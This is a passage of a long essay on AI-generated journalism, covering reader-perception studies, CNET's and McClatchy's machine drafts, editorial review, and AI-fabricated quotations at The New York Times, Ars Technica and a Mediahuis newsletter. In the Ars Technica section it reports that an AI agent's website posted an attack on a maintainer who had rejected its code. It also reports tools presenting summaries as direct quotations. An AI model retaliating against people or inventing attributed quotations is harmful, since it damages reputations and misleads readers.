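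This can't be the whole explanation. For quality, Graefe and Bohlken found that both the byline (by 0.3) and the text (by 1.6) favoured humans, yet the descriptive studies favoured machines by 0.6. Two effects that favour humans would not normally add up to one that favours machines, so the studies must have used articles of quite different quality. Graefe and Bohlken suspect this too, and decline to draw practical conclusions from the comparisons of texts. The overall figure of zero for credibility is therefore an average of conflicting results, and poor evidence that readers don't care who writes the news.

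Later meta-analyses focus on the declared source and agree more closely. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that machine authorship slightly reduced credibility. It had no overall effect on how readers evaluated the news, but they judged it more negatively on social and political topics than on environmental ones, and when a machine had actually written the text. A third meta-analysis, by Kim, Lee and Park, covers 31 studies and also finds that the AI label reduces credibility slightly.

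Kim, Lee and Park found that a machine byline carried a larger penalty when a human had written the text, the reverse of Wang and Huang's result. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns credibility and the other general evaluations. The credibility ratings from 2014 fit Kim and colleagues' result better, since the machine byline lowered the ratings of the journalists' articles by 0.2 points and did not lower those of the software's articles. Kim and colleagues also saw a trend by topic, but it could have been chance. The small penalty is a dependable finding, but it is still unclear which articles it affects most.

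### The readability gap, and how language models closed it

Graefe and Bohlken's figures for readability look far too large. In the 2014 experiment, the published standard errors imply that individual readability ratings of the football articles had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The gap between the truthfully labelled articles was also 0.9 points, so d was about 1. For the finance articles it was about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.9, a d of 5.1 would need a gap of 4.6 points, but the largest possible gap on the scale is 4. This casts some doubt on the other values in the meta-analysis too. Readers did find template stories harder to read, but an advantage of half to one standard deviation for human writers is more believable than one of three or five.

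"Readability" in these studies mostly means enjoyment, as the adjectives "entertaining" and "vivid" suggest. A reader can be bored by an earnings report and still understand it. Comprehension matters more, and automated stories did worse on that too. In Thurman's *Too many numbers and worse word choice*, 3,135 British readers each read one of 24 published articles, 12 of them automated. Readers found the automated articles significantly harder to understand, though they were just as satisfied with the character of the writing and with its structure and flow. The automated articles came from the local news project RADAR, and according to City St George's, the London university, sub-editors had worked on them before publication.

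Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman likewise found in *Audience Reception of News Articles Made with Various Levels of Automation* (2023) that readers understood manually written articles better, including the numbers in them, but did not like them better. An accurate story can leave readers with the wrong idea if they misunderstand its figures, and they may not rate it any lower.

Template stories account for most of this evidence. With language models the gap has closed and may have reversed. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024), in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, showed 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland excerpts from articles on Swiss politics. One group read what journalists at the public broadcaster had written, another read ChatGPT's rewrites of those articles, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from the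 headline and opening summary alone. None of them knew about the AI at this stage. Their average ratings, again from 1 to 5, hardly differed:

| | Journalists | Rewritten by ChatGPT | Written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Expertise | 3.56 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Readability | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the AI's version easier to read about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text. Dull prose used to be a clue that software had written a story, and readers who still rely on that clue will now often mistake AI text for human writing.

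### Why high ratings are weak evidence of trustworthiness

Equal credibility ratings do not by themselves justify equal trust, because participants in these studies usually had nothing to check an article against, and the researchers were not testing whether they would notice mistakes. For instance, a participant with no other source on Netflix would have had little reason to rate the Associated Press's false 2015 report on the company's earnings below a correct one.

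Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people could not tell whether short news texts came from a human or a machine. The team had first checked the machine texts for factual consistency so that participants would judge style rather than spot hallucinations. That is a sensible way to study style, but it means the study did not test how errors affect readers' judgments. The result is also shaky because only about 2% of the texts were human-written and the reported numbers are inconsistent. If 1,054 people each judged at least five texts, they would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, but Loth and colleagues report 2,318.

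Errors would barely change average credibility ratings even if researchers left them in the articles. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports a manual check of 983 news articles generated by language models, about 3% of which showed signs of hallucination. At that rate, someone who reads two articles has a 94% chance of seeing no flawed article (0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94). If every reader of a flawed article caught the error and took two points off its credibility rating, the average for all the articles would fall by 0.06 points (0.03 × 2). That is about the size of the standard error, the typical chance variation, in Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of credibility ratings, so the drop would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

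For their third group, ChatGPT had only a headline and a short summary to work from, so everything else in those articles had to come from its training data or be made up. Readers still found them as credible as the broadcaster's originals. However, the credibility score combined the adjectives "biased", "fair" and "objective", which don't measure whether an article is true. An article can sound fair even if it includes an invented detail about a vote in parliament.

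People also tend to believe fluent writing more. Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, combined 85 studies and found a large correlation between how fluent a message is and how credible people find it. Readers' knowledge of the topic had no significant relationship with credibility. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a high credibility rating for their text partly reflects its fluency.

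A test of trust would have to vary both whether the article is true and who appears to have written it. Researchers could show readers a correct and a false version of the Netflix report under each byline and see under which byline readers were better at telling the true version from the false one. The studies of declared and actual source can't measure this because they have no false version.

### How many readers notice the byline

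A byline can affect only readers who notice it. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, showed 820 Americans a weather or stock market story attributed either to "Blake Campbell, reporter" or to "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half first read an instruction, shown for at least five seconds, that said whether a human or an algorithm had written the story. Just after reading the story, about 98% of this group knew who the author was supposed to be, compared with no more than 53% of those who had not seen the instruction.

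The machine byline lowered credibility only among people who had read the instruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated trustworthiness at an average of 5.10 for the human byline and 4.57 for the algorithm. Among the others, the byline made no significant difference to credibility. Overall, the byline had no significant effect on nine of the eleven ratings, including accuracy, fairness and bias. It also didn't matter whether the story reported only figures or added a political interpretation, such as crediting President Biden's policies for a rise in the stock market.

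Inattention may be only part of the reason. If half of the uninstructed readers noticed the byline and reacted as strongly as the instructed ones, the penalty in their group should have been about half as large, but it was close to zero. Perhaps the instruction made people suspicious by hinting that the author was something to worry about, though the sample is too small to be sure. Either way, many earlier findings of "no effect" are hard to interpret because, as Waddell points out, some of those studies did not report whether participants remembered the author.

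The penalty looks much larger when people choose between stories. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans pairs of social media posts and asked which they trusted more and which they would rather read. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which participants believed used no human journalists. They rated AI-attributed news as negatively as news from outlets on the opposing political side. People who see only a headline in a feed have little to judge besides its source, while those who have read a whole article can judge the writing. The participants had also just read that some of the items came from AI, much like Waddell's instructed group.

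Readers can trust machines less for reasons other than perceived bias. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but saw the AI journalists as less biased.

### The temptation to hide the machine

If a human name raises ratings, a publisher has a reason to use one. Graefe and colleagues warned that their results "might tempt publishers to assign human names to computer-written articles", and argued that publishers should commit to revealing who wrote each article. Graefe and Bohlken worried that publishers might instead leave out the byline. The temptation has grown with language models. In a 2022 study, readers lost trust in true stories after learning that AI had helped write them. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, written by one of that study's co-authors, cites one survey in which 94% of news readers wanted to know when AI was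 used and another in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI.

Hiding the machine's authorship raises ratings only slightly, though. In the 2014 experiment, a false human byline added between 0 and 0.3 points to the software's ratings on a five-point scale. Graefe and Bohlken advise news organisations not to worry too much about the effect on credibility and quality, as long as the articles are equally good. If Waddell is right that about half of readers don't register an ordinary byline, an honest one lowers ratings only a little, but it also informs only about half of readers. That is a reason to make the disclosure more noticeable, which might lower ratings further.

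The 2014 experiment also doesn't show what a publisher would gain by not saying who or what wrote an article, because it compared a human name with a machine name and had no articles without a byline. A University of Kansas study, reported in *Readers more likely to distrust news from AI articles*, suggests that the publisher might gain nothing. When the byline said only "staff writer", readers assumed that AI had written part of the article, because no person's name was on it. A publisher that wants the benefit of a human author may therefore have to print a person's name, and printing a false one is plainly a lie, while leaving the name out may not be.

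Readers also say they dislike not being told who wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked ways of attributing online comments and put "no disclosure" last, below comments written entirely by AI. This dislike deters nondisclosure less than the ranking suggests, because participants could see that one option hid something, while readers of an unlabelled article may never wonder who wrote it.

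Gilardi and colleagues offer the most direct reply to Graefe and Bohlken's worry. After participants had rated the articles, the researchers told them how the texts had been produced and asked whether they wanted to read on. Willingness to continue averaged 2.48 out of 5 for journalists' articles, 3.08 for ChatGPT's rewrites and 3.18 for articles that ChatGPT had written, so disclosure made people keener to continue. But wanting to read more is different from believing the article, and Gilardi and colleagues think that curiosity may explain the result. If so, the effect might fade at a newspaper that labelled its stories every day. Willingness to read AI-generated news in future stayed below 2.5 in every group.

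Better-calibrated trust is a stronger argument for concealment than higher ratings. If a publisher's machine-written stories are as accurate as its reporters' stories, but a label makes readers believe them less, then removing the label would leave readers' trust better calibrated. Darden's example of readers losing trust in true material is such a case. But a publisher with unreliable software would gain just as much from removing the label, and readers could not tell the two publishers apart. Nor could they learn from experience which kind of text tends to be wrong.

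Concealment can also fail. Most readers may be unable to recognise a language model's writing, but *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such people accurately detect AI-generated articles. Its tests paired articles from American newspapers, magazines and the Associated Press with AI versions under the same headlines. One frequent user can expose a false byline to everyone else. The experiments with false bylines don't show how much trust a publisher would lose after being exposed, because participants still believed the byline when they gave their opinions.

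## Machine drafts checked by editors: CNET in 2023 and McClatchy in 2026

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology website, began publishing personal finance explainers that software had drafted. The byline read "CNET Money Staff", which most readers would take to mean people. CNET disclosed the software's role only to readers who hovered over the byline, and Windows Central's *CNET proves the point* describes the disclosure as "originally hidden".

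The explainers covered basic subjects such as compound interest and how to cash a check without a bank account. Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, said CNET wanted to see whether the tool could help a "busy staff of reporters and editors", according to The Shortcut's *CNET comes clean about its use of AI writers*. *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes her explanation that editors first generated an outline, then expanded, added to and edited the draft (Tobitt, 2026). CNET used its own tool, not ChatGPT, and the 77 articles made up about 1% of what the site published in that period.

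An editor can check an Associated Press earnings report against the company's announcement. An explainer about compound interest isn't based on a single document, so CNET's editors had to know whether each statement was true or look it up.

In January 2023 the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles. Guglielmo responded that an editor with expertise in the subject had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" each one. Futurism then checked some of them and reported mistakes. Windows Central counted at least four.

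### The $10,300 mistake

The explainer on compound interest told readers that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, as B&T's *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* reports. The usual formula is

final balance = initial balance × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

where r is the yearly interest rate, n is the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t is the number of years. With one payment of interest after one year, this gives:

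- Final balance: $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300
- Interest earned: $10,300 − $10,000 = $300

The article overstated the earnings by a factor of 34, in effect promising a return of 103%. It had introduced the formula as a way to calculate compound interest, but the formula gives the whole balance, including the money the saver put in. An editor who checked the calculation would have got $10,300 and might well have missed that the article wrongly described this balance as earnings.

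CNET's correction of 16 January was 163 words long, according to Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*. CNET also put a note at the top of its other AI-drafted articles saying that editors were reviewing them for accuracy. The note usefully warned readers about articles in which nobody had yet found an error. CNET was less gracious in its statement to Vice, which said that staff were looking for more errors that editors had missed, "as humans make mistakes, too".

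### Forty-one corrections

The CNET Money team then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Guglielmo described the corrections only in general terms:

| Type | How many | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | "small number" | Errors that needed "substantial correction" |
| Minor | "several" | Incomplete company names, transposed numbers, vague language |

These two amounts must add up to 41, so at least one is larger than it sounds. Classifying transposed digits as minor is also generous, because they can turn an interest rate of 2.9% into 9.2%, which is not a minor error for someone choosing a loan.

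Some of the 41 corrected articles may only have had wording that senior editors thought vague, although The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* reports that editors found "incorrect information" in all of them. CNET reported no similar audit of explainers by its human writers, so the 53% correction rate doesn't show that the software was worse than they were.

The CNET case is much better evidence about the editing. CNET said its editors had checked all 77 articles before publication, but when the same team reviewed them again, it found something to correct in more than half. The editors probably caught more the second time because they knew there were errors to find, rather than because they had learned more about personal finance.

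CNET paused the tool, changed the byline from "CNET Money Staff" to "CNET Money" and displayed the AI disclosure more clearly. The new byline no longer suggested a human author, but it still named a section of the website rather than whoever had written or checked the article.

CNET also promised better plagiarism checks. MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, relaying a Futurism report, adds that an editor at CNET's owner, Red Ventures, told staff about a new "AI likeness" score, meant to help ensure that the text read as though a person had written it and was "not going to get tagged as being AI content". It is odd to make a disclosure more prominent while making the text harder to recognise as AI-written. CNET's later AI policy states that no article on the site has been completely written by AI, and that articles with an AI disclosure "may contain portions" of generated text,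 but a reader can't tell which portions.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

In 2026, McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, used software for a safer task than CNET had. Its "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, makes new versions of articles that McClatchy reporters have already published.

According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor gives the tool the web address of one or more McClatchy articles, selects up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can also produce a bulleted summary, a video script or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April the *Miami Herald* published a story of nearly 1,100 words by the reporter Howard Cohen about the scales that customers at Publix supermarkets have stood on for decades. Eight days later it published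 a 212-word bulleted version, with a link to Cohen's story and an AI disclaimer at the bottom.

Someone checking this summary has a complete source to compare it with, which CNET's editors did not. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at *The Sacramento Bee* and vice chair of its union, told CapRadio, a public radio station, that the tool is not supposed to use anything outside the story it is given. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) also quotes the *Bee*'s AI policy. The policy assured readers who had heard that AI can "hallucinate" that "Our automated content does not use that type of technology." A general policy like this can become false, with its wording unchanged, when a newsroom adopts new tools. The statement may have been true of the template systems McClatchy had used for house sales and weather, but it was not true of a tool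 that runs on a language model.

### Whose name goes on the result

In spring 2026 the credit on an article from the tool depended on which newspaper published it. TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) report these versions:

| Newspaper | Credit |
|---|---|
| *Centre Daily Times* | "Reporting by [reporter]. Produced with AI assistance" |
| *Miami Herald* | "produced using AI based on original work by [reporter]" |
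| *The Sacramento Bee* | "Edited by [editor], story produced with AI assistance" |
| *The Wichita Eagle*, *The News & Observer* | The reporter's ordinary byline, on drafts the reporter had substantially reworked |

The differences came mostly from labour contracts. Reporters at the *Miami Herald* and the *Bee* had some control over their bylines, while the *Centre Daily Times* had no union. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told a meeting in March that if reporters had no contractual right to remove their names, "we're going to use their name".

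The *Miami Herald*'s wording is the clearest about who did what. The *Bee*'s is also useful because it names an editor who can answer for the article. "Reporting by" is accurate too, but a reader who sees a reporter's name first could easily assume that the reporter wrote or at least approved the text.

Vetter thought a plain AI label gave reporters too little credit for their original work. That is a reasonable complaint, but many of the reporters did not want this kind of credit. Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, gave a more practical reason for using their names, which was to show "authority" to Google.

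After an update on 7 April, McClatchy's tool no longer added an AI disclaimer to its Google-oriented explainers, so staff had to remember to add one. That month, the company also took down the public AI guidelines on the *Miami Herald*'s website.

*McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) was drafted by AI and has a more direct credit. Its page lists the software as author and Abu-Fadel as editor.

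### A missing line in Sacramento

In April the *Bee* used the tool to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version before publication, as McClatchy's policy required, but missed the mistake. The *Bee* later removed the line without publishing a correction, which apparently breached company policy.

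Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, replied that journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual". He said an editor had changed the article because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement.

Columbia Journalism Review calls the sentence an error and Farmer calls it unclear. Readers can't judge because the sentence is gone. An editor's note with the original wording and the statement's actual source could have settled the matter. The silent edit also left anyone who had read the first version with a possibly false account of a serious allegation.

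A McClatchy negotiator had told the *Bee*'s union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Attaching one woman's experience to another changes a fact without adding any. The language models that summarised basketball games made a similar mistake when they credited one player's baskets to another. Restricting a model to its source therefore does not prevent such errors. The *Bee*'s other known errors were milder, such as evening roundups that confused the days of the week.

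### The reporters' objections

On 27 March, 31 of the 35 members of the *Bee*'s union told management they would withhold their bylines from the tool's articles. In TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, Lange called the tool "a betrayal of the public's trust". Lange, who writes about traffic deaths, did not want to tell bereaved families that the newspaper might feed their stories to a chatbot. Management agreed to leave the reporters' names off those articles.

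Bryan Clark, of the *Idaho Statesman*'s union, said that reporters who withheld their names might fall behind in page views, which managers track. Unions at several McClatchy newspapers filed grievances, arguing that the company had introduced the tool without the notice their contracts required.

At the *Centre Daily Times*, the tool's articles originally carried a generic AI byline, but in February McClatchy began putting reporters' names on them, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. Everyone in the seven-person newsroom joined a union in the spring. Abu-Fadel reports that McClatchy journalists in Washington State went on strike in May for better pay and limits on the use of AI.

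The unions won some of what they wanted. In July, unions at newspapers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that barred McClatchy from replacing staff with AI or disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026). In August, the *Centre Daily Times* reached an agreement that let its journalists withhold their bylines from AI-assisted articles.

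On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, about 40% of its union staff, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). An anonymous person close to the decision told *The New York Times* that the cuts were not about AI. They still left fewer people to check AI output. The *Idaho Statesman* lost three of its four editors, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (2026).

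In November, McClatchy executives presented a plan to build AI agents into daily work across the company. In *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, Keierleber (2026) reports that the plan includes new lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles.

### What the publishers stand to gain

McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff that changes at Google had cut traffic to the company's newspapers by 40%, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* A publisher that loses readers from search can try to reach them with more articles in more forms, which the tool produces cheaply. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports that the tool wrote four of the company's five most-read articles in April. Before the September layoffs, McClatchy also pointed out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier.

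Some of these articles may be more useful than their critics allow. What's New in Publishing mocks a *Centre Daily Times* article aimed at people searching for something to do on Memorial Day weekend. The article reported that the Pennsylvania Military Museum was still closed for renovation. Although a reporter's story had already made that clear, the new article could have saved a family a wasted drive.

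The best case for machine drafts comes from Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a desk that opened there in January 2026. Reporters send their notes to a specialist, Joshua Newman, who turns them into articles with an in-house version of ChatGPT. Newman and the reporter both check each article, especially the quotations, which the software is most likely to get wrong. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, said that reporters produced as many stories as before and had gained a day a week for reporting. One of them, Hannah Drown, spent time in rural Lorain County listening to farmers who feared losing their land.

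Atassi also said that no AI errors had reached publication, but the desk was only weeks old, and Atassi could count only the errors that someone had noticed. Still, the arrangement has an advantage for accuracy. Cleveland.com's editor, Chris Quinn, did not want more stories, so the amount of text to check stayed the same, and the reporter who had gathered the facts was among the people checking it. At McClatchy, by contrast, Nelson told staff, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." If an editor handles ten articles in an eight-hour day, each can get 48 minutes. If six machine-made versions are added, each gets 30. Some McClatchy reporters said the tool had slowed them down because they had to correct its mistakes.

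### The reporter on honeymoon

Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers use without mentioning it. Stories from the Cleveland desk therefore carry only the reporter's name, unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. In that case the reporter shares the byline with the "Express Desk".

In September 2026, Cleveland.com published an Express Desk article about a county law director who was stepping down, under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it" and had not supplied any of the reporting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*). Cleveland.com removed her name and added a note that read, "A reporter's byline was added to the story in error."

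The note was a better response than the *Bee*'s silent edit, although it left out how the error had happened. Express Desk articles carry a statement that staff have "reviewed and edited" them. If someone reviewed this one, they either didn't look at the byline or didn't know that Durbin was away. The mistake matters more at Cleveland.com than at most newspapers, because a reporter's name there is supposed to mean that the reporter has checked the machine's draft, and readers couldn't tell that Durbin hadn't checked this one.

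### Nine minutes an article

Quartz, a business news website, relies on one writer for nearly all its daily web reporting. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles on 8 October under the byline Cris Tolomia. Tolomia appears to use AI heavily, and most of the site's articles rewrite reports from elsewhere. Waugh found no biography or email address for Tolomia on the site, so a reader who spotted an error could not write to Tolomia about it.

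Waugh estimated the day's output at about 20,000 words, or 385 words an article. Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day allows just over nine minutes for each. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 1.6 minutes to read the draft and another 1.6 to read a source of the same length. That leaves about six minutes to find the source, run the tool, fix the draft, write a headline and publish. Even a 12-hour day allows less than 14 minutes an article. One person could read all of this text but would have little time to make phone calls about it.

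The same sum for other publishers gives very different results. TheWrap mentions an editor at *Fortune* who used AI to produce more than 600 articles in eight months. For CNET, I assume ten weeks of publication:

| | Articles | Working days | Minutes per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET Money team | 77 | about 50 | about 310 |
| *Fortune* editor | over 600 | about 170 | about 135 |
| Quartz writer | at least 52 | 1 | about 9 |

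These figures assume one person who works eight hours a day and does nothing else, so they show only how much time the volume of articles allowed. Nine minutes is too short for a proper check, but having plenty of time does not guarantee one. Although CNET's editors had other work, one or two short explainers a day should not have overwhelmed a team, and more than half of the explainers needed correcting.

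### Why fluent drafts are hard to check

Clumsy or evasive prose in a human draft can often show an editor that the writer was unsure of something, but a language model's fluent draft lacks this clue.

The errors at CNET and the *Bee* were also made up of correct information. The figure of $10,300 was the right answer to a different question, and each woman's experience in the Swalwell article came from the original story. An editor could have found every name and detail in the source and still missed the mistake. To catch it, the editor had to read the source closely alongside the draft and check how the details fitted together. Reading the 212-word Publix summary takes less than a minute. Reading Cohen's story as well takes five and a half minutes, and comparing the two takes longer.

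Knowing the story well may help less than expected in catching errors. The *Bee*'s reporters knew which woman had said what, so they may have read the sentence as it should have been. A run of good drafts probably makes errors even easier to miss. After 50 drafts without an error, an editor has some reason to read the next one faster, which is how people come to rely too much on a machine.

With a human draft, an editor can also ask the writer where a fact came from. Editors at Cleveland.com can still do this, because they can ask the reporter who took the notes. CNET's editors had no reporter to ask, because nobody had gathered the facts.

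### What would show that a review took place

"Reviewed by an editor" can mean that someone checked every statement or only glanced at the headline. The phrase also matters legally in the European Union, where human review can exempt a text from the labelling rule. McClatchy's AI page stated that people reviewed all AI work first. Yet Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that in contract talks in January 2026, the company crossed out a sentence that would have forbidden publication without human "editorial review". By April it had tentatively agreed to human involvement where AI content relied "substantially" on a reporter's work. McClatchy said it wanted flexibility, as companies normally do in contracts, but readers should give less weight to a promise the company was reluctant to make binding.

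When an article carries an editor's name, as at the *Bee*, readers know who is responsible for the review but not what the editor did. A saved copy of the machine's draft would show what changed before publication, but it would be imperfect evidence of checking. An editor can polish sentences without checking any facts, or check every fact and find nothing to change. A better record would list each factual statement beside the source passage that supports it. For a 212-word summary the list would be short, and making it would force the editor to compare each statement with the source.

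Even a complete record would show only that a review happened. The *Bee*'s reporters did review the Swalwell article. A newsroom could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose a senior editor secretly puts 20 false statements into a batch of drafts, and the reviewers find 16 of them, or 80%. They also find 40 real errors in the same drafts. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 40 are 80% of the total, so the drafts contained 50 and the reviewers missed ten. The senior editor would remove the remaining planted errors before publication, but the ten real ones would be published. The number missed would probably be higher than ten, because an error invented for a test is likely to be easier to spot than one like CNET's "earn" in front of $10,300.

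## Invented quotations and how newspapers corrected them

Cleveland.com's editors check quotations with special care because their software is most likely to get those wrong. In 2026 the same kind of error became public at several publications. Their writers had used AI tools to find, extract or summarise what people had said, and the tools returned words that nobody had said.

A writer who quotes someone claims that the person holds a view and expressed it in those words. A fair summary supports only the first claim, so putting it in quotation marks makes it false, even though it reads the same.

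### Pierre Poilievre in *The New York Times*

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. The article attributed remarks to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, that he never made. It reported that in a March speech he had called Conservatives who defected to Carney's Liberals "turncoats" who should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow".

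In *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Cyca (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine. The reporter, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript but was actually a summary written as direct speech. The reporter could have discovered this by watching the video.

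The sentence would have been inaccurate even without the quotation marks. In the April speech that the article now quotes, Poilievre said that when members switch parties, their constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing a new power for voters, but in the invented quotation he orders particular people to resign that night.

A reader called Iris caught the error within a day, after looking through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the remark, and asked the reporter about it on Bluesky, a social network. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after that question, and said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

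Willison (2026), a blog about software, reproduces much of the editors' note at the foot of the article. The editors described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" and said the reporter should have checked it. They added that Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats" in the April speech.

The newspaper was harder on a freelancer whose book review contained language that an AI tool had added from a review in *The Guardian*. It stopped working with the freelancer and put a note at the top of the review calling the episode "a clear violation of The Times's standards". Cyca argues that dismissing freelancers is an easy way for publications to look strict without examining their own processes. Pugliese reports in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* that after the Poilievre case, in which a staff member had made the mistake, the newspaper sent all its freelancers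 a reminder of its AI policy. The newspaper described the memo as periodic, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

### Scott Shambaugh in Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website, and Shambaugh wrote about it on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica covered the story, with quotations it attributed to the blog. One was a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found no such sentence on the blog.

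Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility in a statement reprinted in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. Edwards was ill with Covid and was adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract passages word for word. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He then wrote from his notes without checking them against the blog.

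Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI tools from collecting its text, suspected instead that a tool had failed to open the page and made up the quotations, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Edwards's account is more troubling for newsrooms because, if it is right, ChatGPT had received the whole post and still produced different words.

The post was only a couple of pages long, as Aftermath points out, and checking the quotations against it would have taken minutes. Readers did check, and Shambaugh wrote on his blog that he had never spoken to Ars Technica. The site removed the article that same Friday, and for a time the link led only to an error page. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, later published a note saying that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. The site later fired Edwards, as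 Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026) reports.

### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he began a newsletter on journalism as the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow. In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the articles and studies he cited for them. The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026) reports that seven of the people quoted denied making the statements in those publications or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else.

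The newsletter had quoted Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, as saying that the next frontier of journalism was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked Bell whether the quotation was genuine, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot," according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

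In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook, and had written from the summaries without verifying them. It is unclear whether he or the tools added the quotation marks. He wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes", which suggests that the tools did. But he also wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation, which suggests that he added them himself. The Irish Times raised this question, and Vandermeersch declined to comment further. The answer matters because a writer who turns a summary into direct speech knows that the wording is not the speaker's.

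Bell disputes that these were paraphrases. In *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), published in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Bell writes that the newsletter attributed quotations to eight experts in a special issue of CJR, but none of them appeared in it. Bell also spent time looking for the "immersive" remark, and Google's AI summary pointed to a speech by someone else. Misquoted people often end up doing this checking, and it is hard for them to be certain they never said something.

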